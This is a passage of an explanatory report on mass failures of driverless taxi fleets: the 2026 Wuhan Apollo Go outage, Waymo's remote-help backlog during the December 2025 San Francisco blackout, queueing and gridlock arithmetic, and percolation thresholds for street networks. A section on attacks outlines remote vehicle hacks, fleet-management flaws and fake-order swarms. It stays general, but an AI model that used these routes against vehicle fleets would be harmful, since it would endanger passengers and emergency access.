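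Nagaraj and Lee distinguish this common shock from contagion, in which a fault passes from one agent to the next. Dividing a network into compartments can contain contagion, but it doesn't help against a common shock if every compartment runs the same model. They see only two remedies for a common shock, which are to prevent the trigger or reduce the sharing. A robotaxi fleet has both problems, since a bad update reaches every car directly, while a mistaken barrier on a shared map spreads from one car to others. The proofs show how the risk arises but do not measure it. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting them to real systems as the central open problem.

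### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless cars stopped in the road in Wuhan, a large city in central China that was the service's biggest market. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and officers went out with transport officials and Apollo Go staff.

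Some cars stopped on the city's elevated ring roads, which have no traffic lights. The doors opened, but according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, some passengers stayed inside because they were in a middle lane with vehicles passing on both sides. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that online videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

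The best-documented case is that of Lu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. His account appears in Wang's article and, it seems, also in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (2026). He pressed the SOS button but could not get through, and the phone function on the rear screen kept hanging up. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car cited a "network issue", while the app still showed the trip as under way. At around 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the side of the road, but Lu did not dare to walk along an elevated road with lorries passing. He called the police and left at about 11 p.m., when officers and an Apollo Go driver arrived.

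Lu told HK01's source that he was stuck for nearly two hours before the car moved. If so, it had stopped soon after 8 p.m., most of an hour before the first call the police mention. He may have misjudged the time, or the outage may have begun earlier than the official account suggests.

Other passengers had similar trouble. One dialled customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A woman named Zhou left with the help of passing traffic police, and Apollo Go still charged her the full fare, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. When the outlet called Apollo Go, the representative claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction and asked for a vehicle number. The SOS button worked for at least one rider, the one who reached an agent after ten minutes. The help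 system may have answered only some calls because it received too many, or because it depended on whatever had failed in the cars.

The outage stopped between a tenth and half of Baidu's Wuhan fleet, depending on which reports are right, and even a tenth is far more than independent faults could produce. Nobody has established how many cars stopped. The police notice, as reproduced by HK01, mentions only "multiple" vehicles. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Carscoops (2026) puts the number at around 200. The size of the fleet is also uncertain. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, gives more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, while Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), which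 relays a Bloomberg report, gives about 400. The Associated Press reported that Baidu operated "hundreds" in the city, which fits the lower figure better.

Neither the city nor Baidu appears to have published a confirmed cause of the stoppage. In the early hours of 1 April, the police preliminarily attributed it to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. The next day a city transport official promised to publish the findings, FintecDaily reports. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April, and the authorities later halted new robotaxi permits nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report. When FintecDaily reported on the partial restart in early September, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

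The more common of two unofficial explanations is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars had stopped at once. Unnamed analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected either a problem with cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms. By July, an Ifeng commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), presented the loss of the cloud connection as established fact without giving a source.

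In the other account, Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop. Carscoops attributes this to an unnamed source, who said the engineers wanted the cars to collect data on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！* (2026) gives a similar account, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, and describes it as a preliminary finding of the investigation, with a final report due by the end of May. That finding, if it exists, would carry more weight than an outside expert's inference, but only second-hand versions of it are available.

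The passengers' evidence does not settle whether the cars stopped because of a communication failure or a stop command. Zhu's argument shows that the stoppages had a shared cause, but either explanation would provide one. Lu's car later drove to the roadside by itself, so its driving system must have been working by then, which is also consistent with both. The company blamed the network in its recorded message and through its customer service agents. That favours a communication failure, but a company in the middle of an outage might give passengers the same explanation for almost anything. Zhou said that her car warned of a problem and then drove for more than ten minutes before it stopped, which is hard to reconcile with a simple order to halt immediately.

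Both accounts describe a common-cause failure, but for the city they differ in what Baidu needs to change. If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, they need a way to reach the roadside without one. If engineers stopped them, the company needs to limit who can send such a command and how many cars it can reach at a time.

No one can yet say how often to expect a mass shutdown of robotaxis. The Associated Press called this one the first reported in China, and Apollo Go had by then been carrying paying passengers in Wuhan without drivers for about three and a half years. One event in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from once every eight months to less than once a century.

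### Attacks and central commands

An operator needs a channel to every car to fix defects quickly, and may need to halt cars quickly in an emergency. An intruder who gains control of that channel can use it too. The calculation in the worked example would then change, because it assumes that the shared cause occurs at a random hour, whereas an attacker can wait for an evacuation or the evening rush.

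The standard example involves ordinary cars. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a weakness in a Jeep's internet-connected entertainment system to take control from miles away. They cut power to the wheels while a Wired journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles that month. Many owners had to install the repair themselves from a USB stick, so it spread slowly. A robotaxi operator can repair its fleet remotely in days or hours, but a malicious update could reach the vehicles the same way.

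More recent findings concern the systems that manage cars rather than the cars themselves. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed that they had gained access to a website for Subaru employees, from which they could locate, unlock and start millions of customers' cars. They did not need to break into any of the cars to do this, though none of these functions steers a moving car. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report.

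Public transport is exposed to the same risk. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that the manufacturer could reach the battery and power controls over the mobile network and could in theory stop the buses, though it did not report that this had happened. A transport authority may therefore own its buses without being the only party able to stop them.

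People can disrupt a fleet without controlling its cars. In September 2022, someone placed false orders that sent dozens of Yandex taxis to one part of Moscow, causing a traffic jam that held the drivers for about 40 minutes, according to the company. In 2025, the San Francisco programmer Riley Walz organized a milder version as a prank, in which about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street. In both cases the dispatch system worked as designed, but it was designed for customers who order independently of one another.

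Nagaraj and Lee explain that a uniform fleet attracts attackers because finding one flaw takes about the same effort whether 100 machines share it or 100,000, while the damage it can do grows with the number. They also find that organisations whose systems can infect one another will spend too little on prevention, since much of the benefit goes to others. Their result depends on assumptions about what attackers want and what attacks cost. The difference in scale is clear without the model, though, since a stolen key to a conventional taxi gives a thief access to only one vehicle.

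A government might also want to stop every car, openly and for a public purpose. Goodall starts with the manhunt after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, when the governor of Massachusetts asked people in the Boston area to stay indoors voluntarily. Public transport shut down, and estimates of the day's economic loss ranged from about $240 million to $333 million. Enforcing such an order against unwilling drivers would take far more police than a city has. Crowd control usually requires one officer per 100 people, and Boston could put about one on duty for every 634 residents.

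Automated cars could remove that obstacle. Goodall describes three ways a government could halt them across a large area. It could jam the wireless signals they use, although American law forbids state and local authorities from doing this. It could have roads marked as closed on the digital maps, which might require only a few companies to agree. Or it could block streets with cones or police tape, which the cars would obey as traffic rules. He imagines a future in which most cars drive themselves and many have no steering wheel, so passengers could not take over. He expects governments would then restrict travel more often, for longer and over wider areas, because the cost of enforcement would no longer hold them back.

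This is a prediction about politics, and lawmakers could restrain such powers before anyone used them. But the same technical failure could happen without bad intent. Goodall notes that transport agencies already send road closures to mapping services automatically. A car that follows the map would respond the same way to a closure entered by mistake as to one ordered by officials. If a clerk mistakenly marked a whole district as closed, every car there would respond as designed, and the district would lose its service.

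## What happens when many cars stop and ask for help at once

Few people notice when one driverless car stops and requests advice from remote staff. But during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in 11 hours, and the remote staff fell behind on requests.

### Why a car in doubt stops

Stopping requires less information than any other manoeuvre. A car can stop with working brakes and some information about what is behind it, whereas to cross a junction or change lanes, the software has to locate other road users and predict where they will go, which it may be unable to do reliably. The energy a car brings to a crash grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 30 mph to 15 removes three-quarters of it. Stopping also gives a person time to look at the scene.

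A car that stops can delay or endanger other people on the street. A car stopped for five minutes in the only lane of a street carrying 600 vehicles an hour holds up about 50 of them, one of which may be an ambulance. If it stops in a junction, it can also hold up traffic on the cross street. On a fast road, other drivers may run into it, as online videos from Wuhan showed. Delays don't appear in a car's crash record, so a designer who judges the car by its crashes sees most of the benefit of stopping and little of the harm.

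Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. At a hearing of the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, a lawyer for Waymo said the company had built in a bias towards asking early in its deployment (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). An unnecessary question does little harm when a company has a few dozen cars and plenty of staff. The lawyer added that the approach had worked in earlier, smaller power cuts.

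Cruise's cars had already stalled in groups while waiting for a remote response. In the server failure of June 2022, more than half a dozen of them blocked a San Francisco junction for about two hours, until employees came to drive them away. In August 2023, a day after the commission allowed Cruise to sell rides around the clock, about ten of its cars stalled in the city's North Beach district. Cruise said that phones at a music festival several miles away had overloaded the mobile network and delayed the cars' contact with remote staff. Both stoppages were small, but the second happened in much the same way as the one during the blackout 28 months later.

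### A minimum standard for where a car may stop

The usual definition of the minimal risk condition does not specify whether a stop in a traffic lane qualifies. One example is FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated transport. In a 2022 essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that the definition should settle this question.

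Smith was criticising J3016, the engineering body SAE International's definitions of the levels of driving automation. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the system has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. But J3016 allows that condition to vary with the failure and with the system's design. Smith objected that if the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can manage, then every system that can brake to a halt always reaches it. All of them would count as Level 4, and there would be no Level 3.

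Smith would split the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its driving system. The "expected" condition is the best state the same car could reach in the same surroundings with a sound driving system. At a minimum, he says, the expected condition is a stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the surroundings or the rest of the vehicle make that impossible.

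Smith's examples compare what the car did with what a working driving system could have done. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets the standard. The same is true if a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the car may no longer be able to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do, but a working system could have reached the shoulder, so this one has failed. Smith does not think every such failure deserves blame, but he wants people to call it a failure. He also doesn't want a company to face a lower standard because it left out a backup power supply.

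Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to distinguish from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either, especially in a car built from the start to drive itself.

Pulling over can itself do harm. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. This is a good argument against forcing a car out of its lane when its software cannot reliably interpret the situation. Smith's standard does not require that. Under it, a car that cannot safely reach the roadside should still reduce the risk as best it can, but the company could not describe the result as a success.

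The floor helps less when many cars need it at once. If hundreds of cars look for kerb space in the same darkened streets, some will not find it, and their operators could then claim that the surroundings prevented a better stop.

International rules may not specify how a car reaches such a condition or what the end state is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed United Nations text whose requirements determine only when a car must seek the condition, although the car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on.

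### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the area, some as early as noon. Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back to the depot because its own premises had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests for confirmation than usual, and the remote staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came then. The sun had just set, and unlit streets may have lowered the cars' confidence, but evening traffic could also have contributed.

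Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them in. It gave two somewhat different reasons. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the week after the blackout, linked the pause to the length of the outage and to officials' advice to stay off the streets. In the January filing, the company linked it to the slow answers and the congestion they worsened.

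The filing also records 1,593 "stoppage events", California's term for stops of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People retrieved the remaining cars, some of which had parked out of the way of traffic.

The 1,593 events involved at most 829 different cars, because that is how many were in the area. This averages just under two stops per car, though Waymo has not published how many of the 829 stopped. Several reports mistook the number of events for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That would have been about half of Waymo's American fleet. The Voice of San Francisco reported the figure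 correctly after a Waymo spokesperson pointed out that some cars had stopped more than once.

The city gives its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself, the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The filing describes three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of firefighters or an ambulance crew.

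The first was at the burning substation, where firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to let other units in. Then, at 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near 7th and Natoma Streets, and a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

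The third case was a fire near Grant Avenue. Firefighters set out at 5:32 p.m. The city immediately told robotaxi companies to avoid the area and repeated the message five minutes later. The first unit got through, but a Waymo car blocked the street in front of another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One lasted 53 minutes. The agency believes staff spent most of the total time on hold but cannot document this in detail. The calls took up dispatchers' time on a day when 911 operators received 3,978 calls, about 40 per cent more than usual. Few of the 911 calls were about robotaxis. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

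### Where Waymo and the city differ

| | Waymo | SFMTA, for the city |
|---|---|---|
| First trouble | Surge in requests at about 5 p.m. | Car in firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m.; hotline calls from about 3 p.m. |
| Later course | Service suspended at 5:55 p.m. | Most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. |
| Cars that emergency crews moved | Two that it knows of | At least four incidents |
| Main count | 1,593 stops, not all of them related to dark signals | 42 reported incidents, a serious undercount |

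The times are easier to reconcile than they look. Waymo's claim about the early afternoon concerns dark signals, and the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason. In the evening, cars were still on the streets after Waymo suspended the service. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had let trips in progress continue because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Cars returning to the depot also had to cross junctions, many of which still had dark signals.

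The city is a more reliable source than Waymo on how many cars emergency crews moved, because its own staff moved them and Waymo claims only to know of two. The sources differ less on other retrievals. KQED quotes a Waymo spokesperson's figure of 62 cars retrieved by the company's roadside crews or tow trucks. The transportation authority reports at least 63 retrievals, including two by first responders, and the city's filing allows for as many as 64, which is 4 per cent of the stops.

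Waymo says the main causes of the gridlock were the dark traffic signals and the scale of the outage. This is plausible, since losing the signals in a third of a city would have jammed traffic even without robotaxis. The city's agencies admit that they find it hard to separate the effects of the outage from those of Waymo's cars. But general congestion does not explain why an ambulance stopped behind a particular Waymo car. In seven of the city's 42 incidents, a Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes.

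The company also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is more than four crossings for every stoppage event. That is an achievement, but the count doesn't measure how long the cars took. It could include a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed safely.

Waymo is right that some of the 1,593 stops were ordinary, such as a wait at a crowded merge, but a rough check suggests that most came from the blackout, either at the dark signals or in the traffic jams around them. Waymo's cars in California made about 4 remotely assisted stops per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026. If each of the 829 cars had given 20 rides in those 11 hours, a high estimate, that rate would give about 660 ordinary stops. The rate may have been higher in 2025, but many of the cars were in the area for only part of the time, so the actual number should be lower.

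The city counted 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, using calls to its information and emergency lines and reports from fire and transit staff. This count leaves out stopped cars that nobody reported or that people complained about without giving a location. Transit controllers also heard of more blocked vehicles than they had time to record. The city's count therefore misses some harmful stops, while Waymo's includes harmless ones. The most helpful additional data would be the length and location of each stop, which Waymo reports to the state in confidence. Without them, the city cannot distinguish a two-minute pause on an empty street from a half-hour stop outside a fire station.

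### When help is slow to arrive

Smith returned to his argument in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a few days after the blackout. He places a system at Level 4 if it either keeps moving safely while it waits for help or reaches a minimal risk condition. A system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is, he says, arguably Level 3. By this test, the cars that stopped at dark junctions look like Level 3 cars with nobody in the driver's seat. But human drivers were stuck in the same streets, so some of the cars may have stopped where a human driver would have stopped too.

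The cars were waiting for permission to continue their trips, so a standard that applies only when a car ends its trip would not cover them.

Companies plan for their vehicles losing contact with remote staff. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a lorry's request, for whatever reason, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its cars can find a suitable place to pull over if they lose communication. In San Francisco the connection seems to have held, since Waymo mentions a backlog but not a loss of signal. The plan for a lost connection may never have been used, because the cars could reach the remote staff but the staff were busy.

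A Tesla representative told the commission that the company's ride service had continued without interruption. Each car had a human driver, who could decide what to do at every junction without waiting in a queue for help.

### How the queue for help fills up

As a hypothetical example of the backlog, suppose 800 cars share 20 remote agents and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Together, the agents can handle 40 requests a minute. Each car stands still until it gets its answer.

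If each car needs help once per hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive per minute. On average, 7 agents are busy, and a car almost never waits for a free agent.

Now the signals fail, and each car needs help after every 4 minutes of driving. If all the cars got immediate answers, they would send about 178 requests a minute, but the agents still handle only 40, so they take 20 minutes to answer each of the 800 cars once. In each 20-minute cycle, a car drives for 4 minutes and then stands still for 16, waiting 15.5 minutes for an agent and spending half a minute with one. At any moment, 640 cars, or 80 per cent of the fleet, are not moving.

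With N cars, c agents, S minutes per answer and D minutes of driving between requests, the average wait once the agents are fully occupied is

W = NS/c − D − S

Here NS/c is the 20-minute cycle. If the formula gives a negative number, the agents have time to spare and the wait is short. The table keeps the same 800 cars and 20 agents, changes only how often a car needs help, and assumes that requests come at random times.

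| Driving between requests | Agents needed to keep up | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7 | Under a second | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 13 | Under a second | 2% |
| 20 minutes | 20 | About 20 seconds | 4% |
| 15 minutes | 26 | 4.5 minutes | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 38 | 9.5 minutes | 50% |
| 4 minutes | 89 | 15.5 minutes | 80% |

If each car goes from one request an hour to two, passengers won't notice a difference, but going from one every 20 minutes to one every 10 stops half the fleet. As long as the agents have spare time, they can clear any chance cluster of requests, and the line disappears. Once they are always busy, the line keeps growing until something reduces the number of new requests. In this example, that number falls only because waiting cars don't drive and so don't meet more dark signals. The line stops growing when so few cars are moving that they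 send just 40 requests a minute.

Starting from normal operation, about 460 cars are standing still after five minutes and about 590 after ten. If the power came back when all 640 were stuck, the agents would need roughly another 20 minutes to clear the queue. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

The same arithmetic explains why smaller power cuts gave Waymo no warning. If the signals fail for 100 of the 800 cars and the others drive as usual, about 34 requests arrive per minute and the agents keep up. The agents reach their limit when the signals fail for around 130 cars. An operator could go through many smaller outages and reasonably conclude that its procedure works.

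The example is much worse than the actual blackout. Nearly every request in it leads to a stop of more than two minutes, so the imaginary fleet would log 1,593 such stops in about 40 minutes. Waymo's cars took 11 hours to reach that number, although most of their stops may have come in the evening. One reason for the difference could be that cars often no longer need help by the time an agent replies. Waymo told Markey that this happens with the vast majority of requests, for instance because the software gets a better view of the scene. Only the remaining requests take up an agent's time for long.

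The example is also too optimistic in assuming that every answer gets a car moving. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car that is told it may go still can't move if the car in front is waiting for its own answer, and it may have to ask again once the road clears. If one answer in four is wasted this way, the 20 agents do the work of 15, and the share of the imaginary fleet standing still rises from 80 to 85 per cent.

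Smith suspects that the industry handles such surges badly. He has seen weak systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff can't keep up, and he thinks a poor system can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. A better system might answer the car at the head of a blocked line first, even if its request came last, but the software would have to treat the cars as parts of one traffic jam. Smith is speculating about Waymo, whose later accounts confirm the backlog but don't describe the order in which staff answered requests.

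An operator can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it watches how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the example, the 20 agents could keep up with about 180 cars that each needed help every 4 minutes. But the operator would have to withdraw the other 620 within minutes, and those cars may also reach dark traffic signals on their way to parking spaces.

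### What Waymo's figure of 70 counts

Waymo's staffing became an issue after the company disclosed in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents. KQED reported that Waymo employs 70, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) defines the figure as the number on duty worldwide at any given time. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each, so Waymo probably employs several times as many agents as KQED reported.

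The wait for help depends on how many agents are on duty. Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the time, or 43 per agent on duty, which is close to the 40 in the example. But Waymo's agents form one pool for all its cities, so a city where many cars stop can use agents the other cities don't need. If all 70 served the 800 cars in the example, the average wait would fall from 15.5 minutes to a little over one. About 30 per cent of those cars would still be stopped, and no agents would be left to help the rest of the fleet.

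Fewer than 70 agents may have been able to help, because agents answer only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. About half of them work in the Philippines, and the US half includes the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, towing and contact with the police. The figure of 70 also dates from two months after the blackout, and Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty that evening.

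When many cars ask for help at once, the number of staff free to answer matters far more than where they work. San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators, focused on Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and one asked how the company could justify relying on them in a local emergency. Waymo puts the typical one-way transmission time at 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from American centres, a difference that is negligible in a wait of several minutes. Having staff in another country may even be an advantage if an earthquake closes local offices.

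The surge also seems to have slowed the emergency hotline. According to the transportation authority's summary of the March hearing, Waymo cited the number of requests from its cars as a reason for its slow answers to first responders. Some of the same staff may have been needed for both kinds of call. If so, firefighters who needed a car moved waited longest when the most cars were in the way.

Outsiders can't work out how close any real fleet is to its limit, because they don't know how often its cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose this. Waymo called such figures trade secrets. Waymo's lawyer had made the same claim about the number of stops during the blackout at the commission's hearing on 9 January 2026, arguing that anyone who compared the number with a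 map of the traffic signals that had lost power could learn how the company uses its fleet. Waymo published the number three weeks later.

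## How single cars add up to a blocked city

A car that stops in a lane delays the drivers behind it. If it stays long enough, the queue reaches the previous junction and also delays drivers whose routes don't pass the stopped car.

### From a stopped car to gridlock

A street's capacity is the number of vehicles that can pass a point on it in a given time. One uninterrupted lane carries roughly 1,800 cars an hour, or 30 a minute, and a traffic signal that is green half the time cuts this to about 15 a minute. When cars arrive faster than they can leave, the extra cars form a queue.

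Suppose a car stops at the far end of a one-lane block 100 metres long, and nobody can get round it. Each car in a standing queue takes up about 7 metres, including the gap in front, so the block holds about 14 cars. If ten cars arrive each minute, the block fills in about 84 seconds. If the next car has already entered the junction behind the block, it has to stop there and blocks the cross traffic.

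A second lane slows the growth of the queue behind a stopped car. Suppose 16 cars a minute arrive on a two-lane block and 12 a minute can still get past. The queue grows by four cars a minute and fills the block's 28 spaces in seven minutes. At 20 arrivals a minute, it fills them in three and a half. The same breakdown can therefore be harmless at noon and block a junction at 5 p.m., even if the roadside crew is equally quick both times.

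Once the one-lane queue blocks the junction behind it, cars on the cross street queue too. If they also arrive at ten a minute, their stretch of street fills in another 84 seconds and the queue obstructs the next junction. A city block has four sides, so in under six minutes the queues can reach right round it, to the junction just ahead of the car that started them. This is gridlock, in which queues block the junctions they need to get through. Towing away the first car no longer helps, because the cars behind it now face a blocked junction. Somebody has to back cars out or keep new ones from entering.

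This is the worst case. Most real queues spread more slowly and never form a closed loop, because many drivers take another street when they see a queue, or wait before the junction as the law requires.

Using data from road detectors and taxis in Yokohama, Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo showed in 2008 that traffic flow through a whole district rises as more cars enter, but only until the district holds a certain number of cars. After that, each additional car reduces the flow. An empty robotaxi waiting in the district for its next rider counts towards that number like any other car.

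### When a street network breaks apart

Percolation theory describes how well a network stays connected as its links open or close at random. When a few streets in a city close, drivers go round them. As more close, the detours get longer, but most of the city stays connected. Near a critical level of closures, closing a few more streets splits the network into separate pieces with no route between them.

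*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates this level for Manhattan, assuming that hackers disable many internet-connected cars at the same moment. The method doesn't depend on why the cars stop, so it also applies to a faulty update or the loss of a server.

The researchers began by simulating a three-lane loop of road, which keeps the number of cars constant. Drivers follow the car ahead and change lanes when this brings them and their neighbours closer to their preferred speeds. The researchers then disabled anywhere from none to all of the cars at random, with between 1 and 150 cars per kilometre in each lane. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the runs, when disabled cars happened to line up across all three lanes, and continued in the rest at about 400 cars per lane per hour. The 85 per cent includes runs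 in which most of the cars were disabled, so it is not a forecast. The more useful finding is that the outcome depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre and hardly at all on how many others were trying to move.

The chance of this is simple to calculate. On a two-lane road of length L, two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes form a barrier if their centres are less than a distance s apart, because no other car can then weave between them. The researchers set s at 14 metres. If each car's position is random, a given pair forms a barrier with probability p = (s/L)(2 − s/L). With n disabled cars in each lane there are n² such pairs, so the probability that at least one pair blocks the road is about

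P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n²)

On a three-lane road, a third car has to line up as well, so p² replaces p and n³ replaces n². For a road one kilometre long, the formula gives these results:

| Disabled cars per km in each lane | Chance that two lanes are blocked | Chance that three lanes are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

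The formula closely matched the simulations. It also matched when the researchers took recorded positions of real vehicles on American roads and treated a random selection of them as disabled.

Vivek and colleagues then randomly marked each street on a map of Manhattan as open or blocked, with the probability the formula gives for its length and number of lanes. With up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, only small pieces of the network broke off, and hospitals and fire stations could be reached from nearly everywhere. At about 13, the largest remaining piece was no longer much bigger than the second largest, and access to the emergency services fell steeply. Above 20, almost every street was blocked. Above 30, only junctions beside a hospital had access to one.

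The share of traffic this represents depends on how full the streets are. Thirteen cars per kilometre are about 9 per cent of a lane packed bumper to bumper, but 20 per cent of a lane with 65 cars per kilometre. When Georgia Tech, where most of the researchers worked, announced the study, it said that 20 per cent of all cars at rush hour would be enough to freeze traffic, and 10 per cent would be enough to stop emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

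Disabled cars can block a neighbourhood long before they block the whole city. With 2,500 disabled cars spread over Manhattan, more than 95 per cent of the street links stayed open. Yet in one random run, the same number of cars blocked over 70 per cent of the roads in the area just south of Central Park.

Some of the model's simplifications make the city look too fragile. The formula counts every single-lane street as blocked once any car in the city is disabled, even if that car is on another street. Drivers in the model can't use the oncoming lane or a driveway to get past an obstacle. Disabled cars also never recover, whereas nearly all the stops in the San Francisco blackout ended without anyone retrieving the car.

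Other simplifications make the city look more robust than it is. The Manhattan calculation counts a street as open if a single car could weave through, however long the queue, and it leaves out queues that spill back into junctions. An ambulance could be stuck for half an hour on a street that the calculation counts as open.

### How close present fleets are to the threshold

Today's robotaxi fleets are far too small to break up a city in this way. San Francisco has about 1,000 miles of streets, or some 3,200 kilometres of lane, counting only two lanes per street. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has about 1,200 cars in the wider San Francisco area. If all of them stopped inside the city, there would be fewer than 0.4 per kilometre of lane, about a thirty-fifth of the Manhattan threshold. Reaching that threshold would take roughly 42,000 stopped cars, twice as many as Waymo wants to have in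 all its cities by the end of 2027. San Francisco's threshold may differ from Manhattan's because its streets are different, but not by a factor of 35.

Over 40 million internet-connected vehicles were already on American roads when Vivek and colleagues wrote their paper. A manufacturer that can remotely update millions of privately owned cars has a large enough fleet to reach the threshold in many cities at once.

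The blackout also shows that a fleet can cause trouble below the critical density, because one car in the wrong place held up an ambulance. If all 829 Waymo cars that passed through the affected third of the city had stopped at the same moment, there would have been about 0.8 per kilometre of lane, a seventeenth of the critical density.

The dark traffic signals had already greatly reduced the streets' capacity that evening, and other emergencies would do the same. Hoodline (2025) reports that after the blackout Jeffrey Tumlin, a former head of San Francisco's transport agency, asked what would happen if even more driverless cars failed together in a major earthquake. Rubble and fallen wires would already have closed many streets, so it would take fewer stopped cars to cut off a neighbourhood.

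Citywide averages also don't show how robotaxis cluster. The calculation assumes that disabled cars are scattered at random, but robotaxis go where the riders are, and on some nights riders gather in one place. Twenty cars standing nose to tail fill 140 metres of a lane, a local density more than ten times the Manhattan threshold.

### Flat batteries on 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to the northern edge of San Francisco on 4 July 2026 to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, a spokesman for the mayor said in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). The bridge was closed, and there are few other ways out of the Presidio, the former army base beside it. About a dozen Waymo cars were stranded, according to an early report, but there were probably more. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke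 streets* (2026) quotes a witness who saw about 20, and KQED published a photograph captioned as showing more than 30 stuck in the show's only parking area. Waymo declined to give a number.

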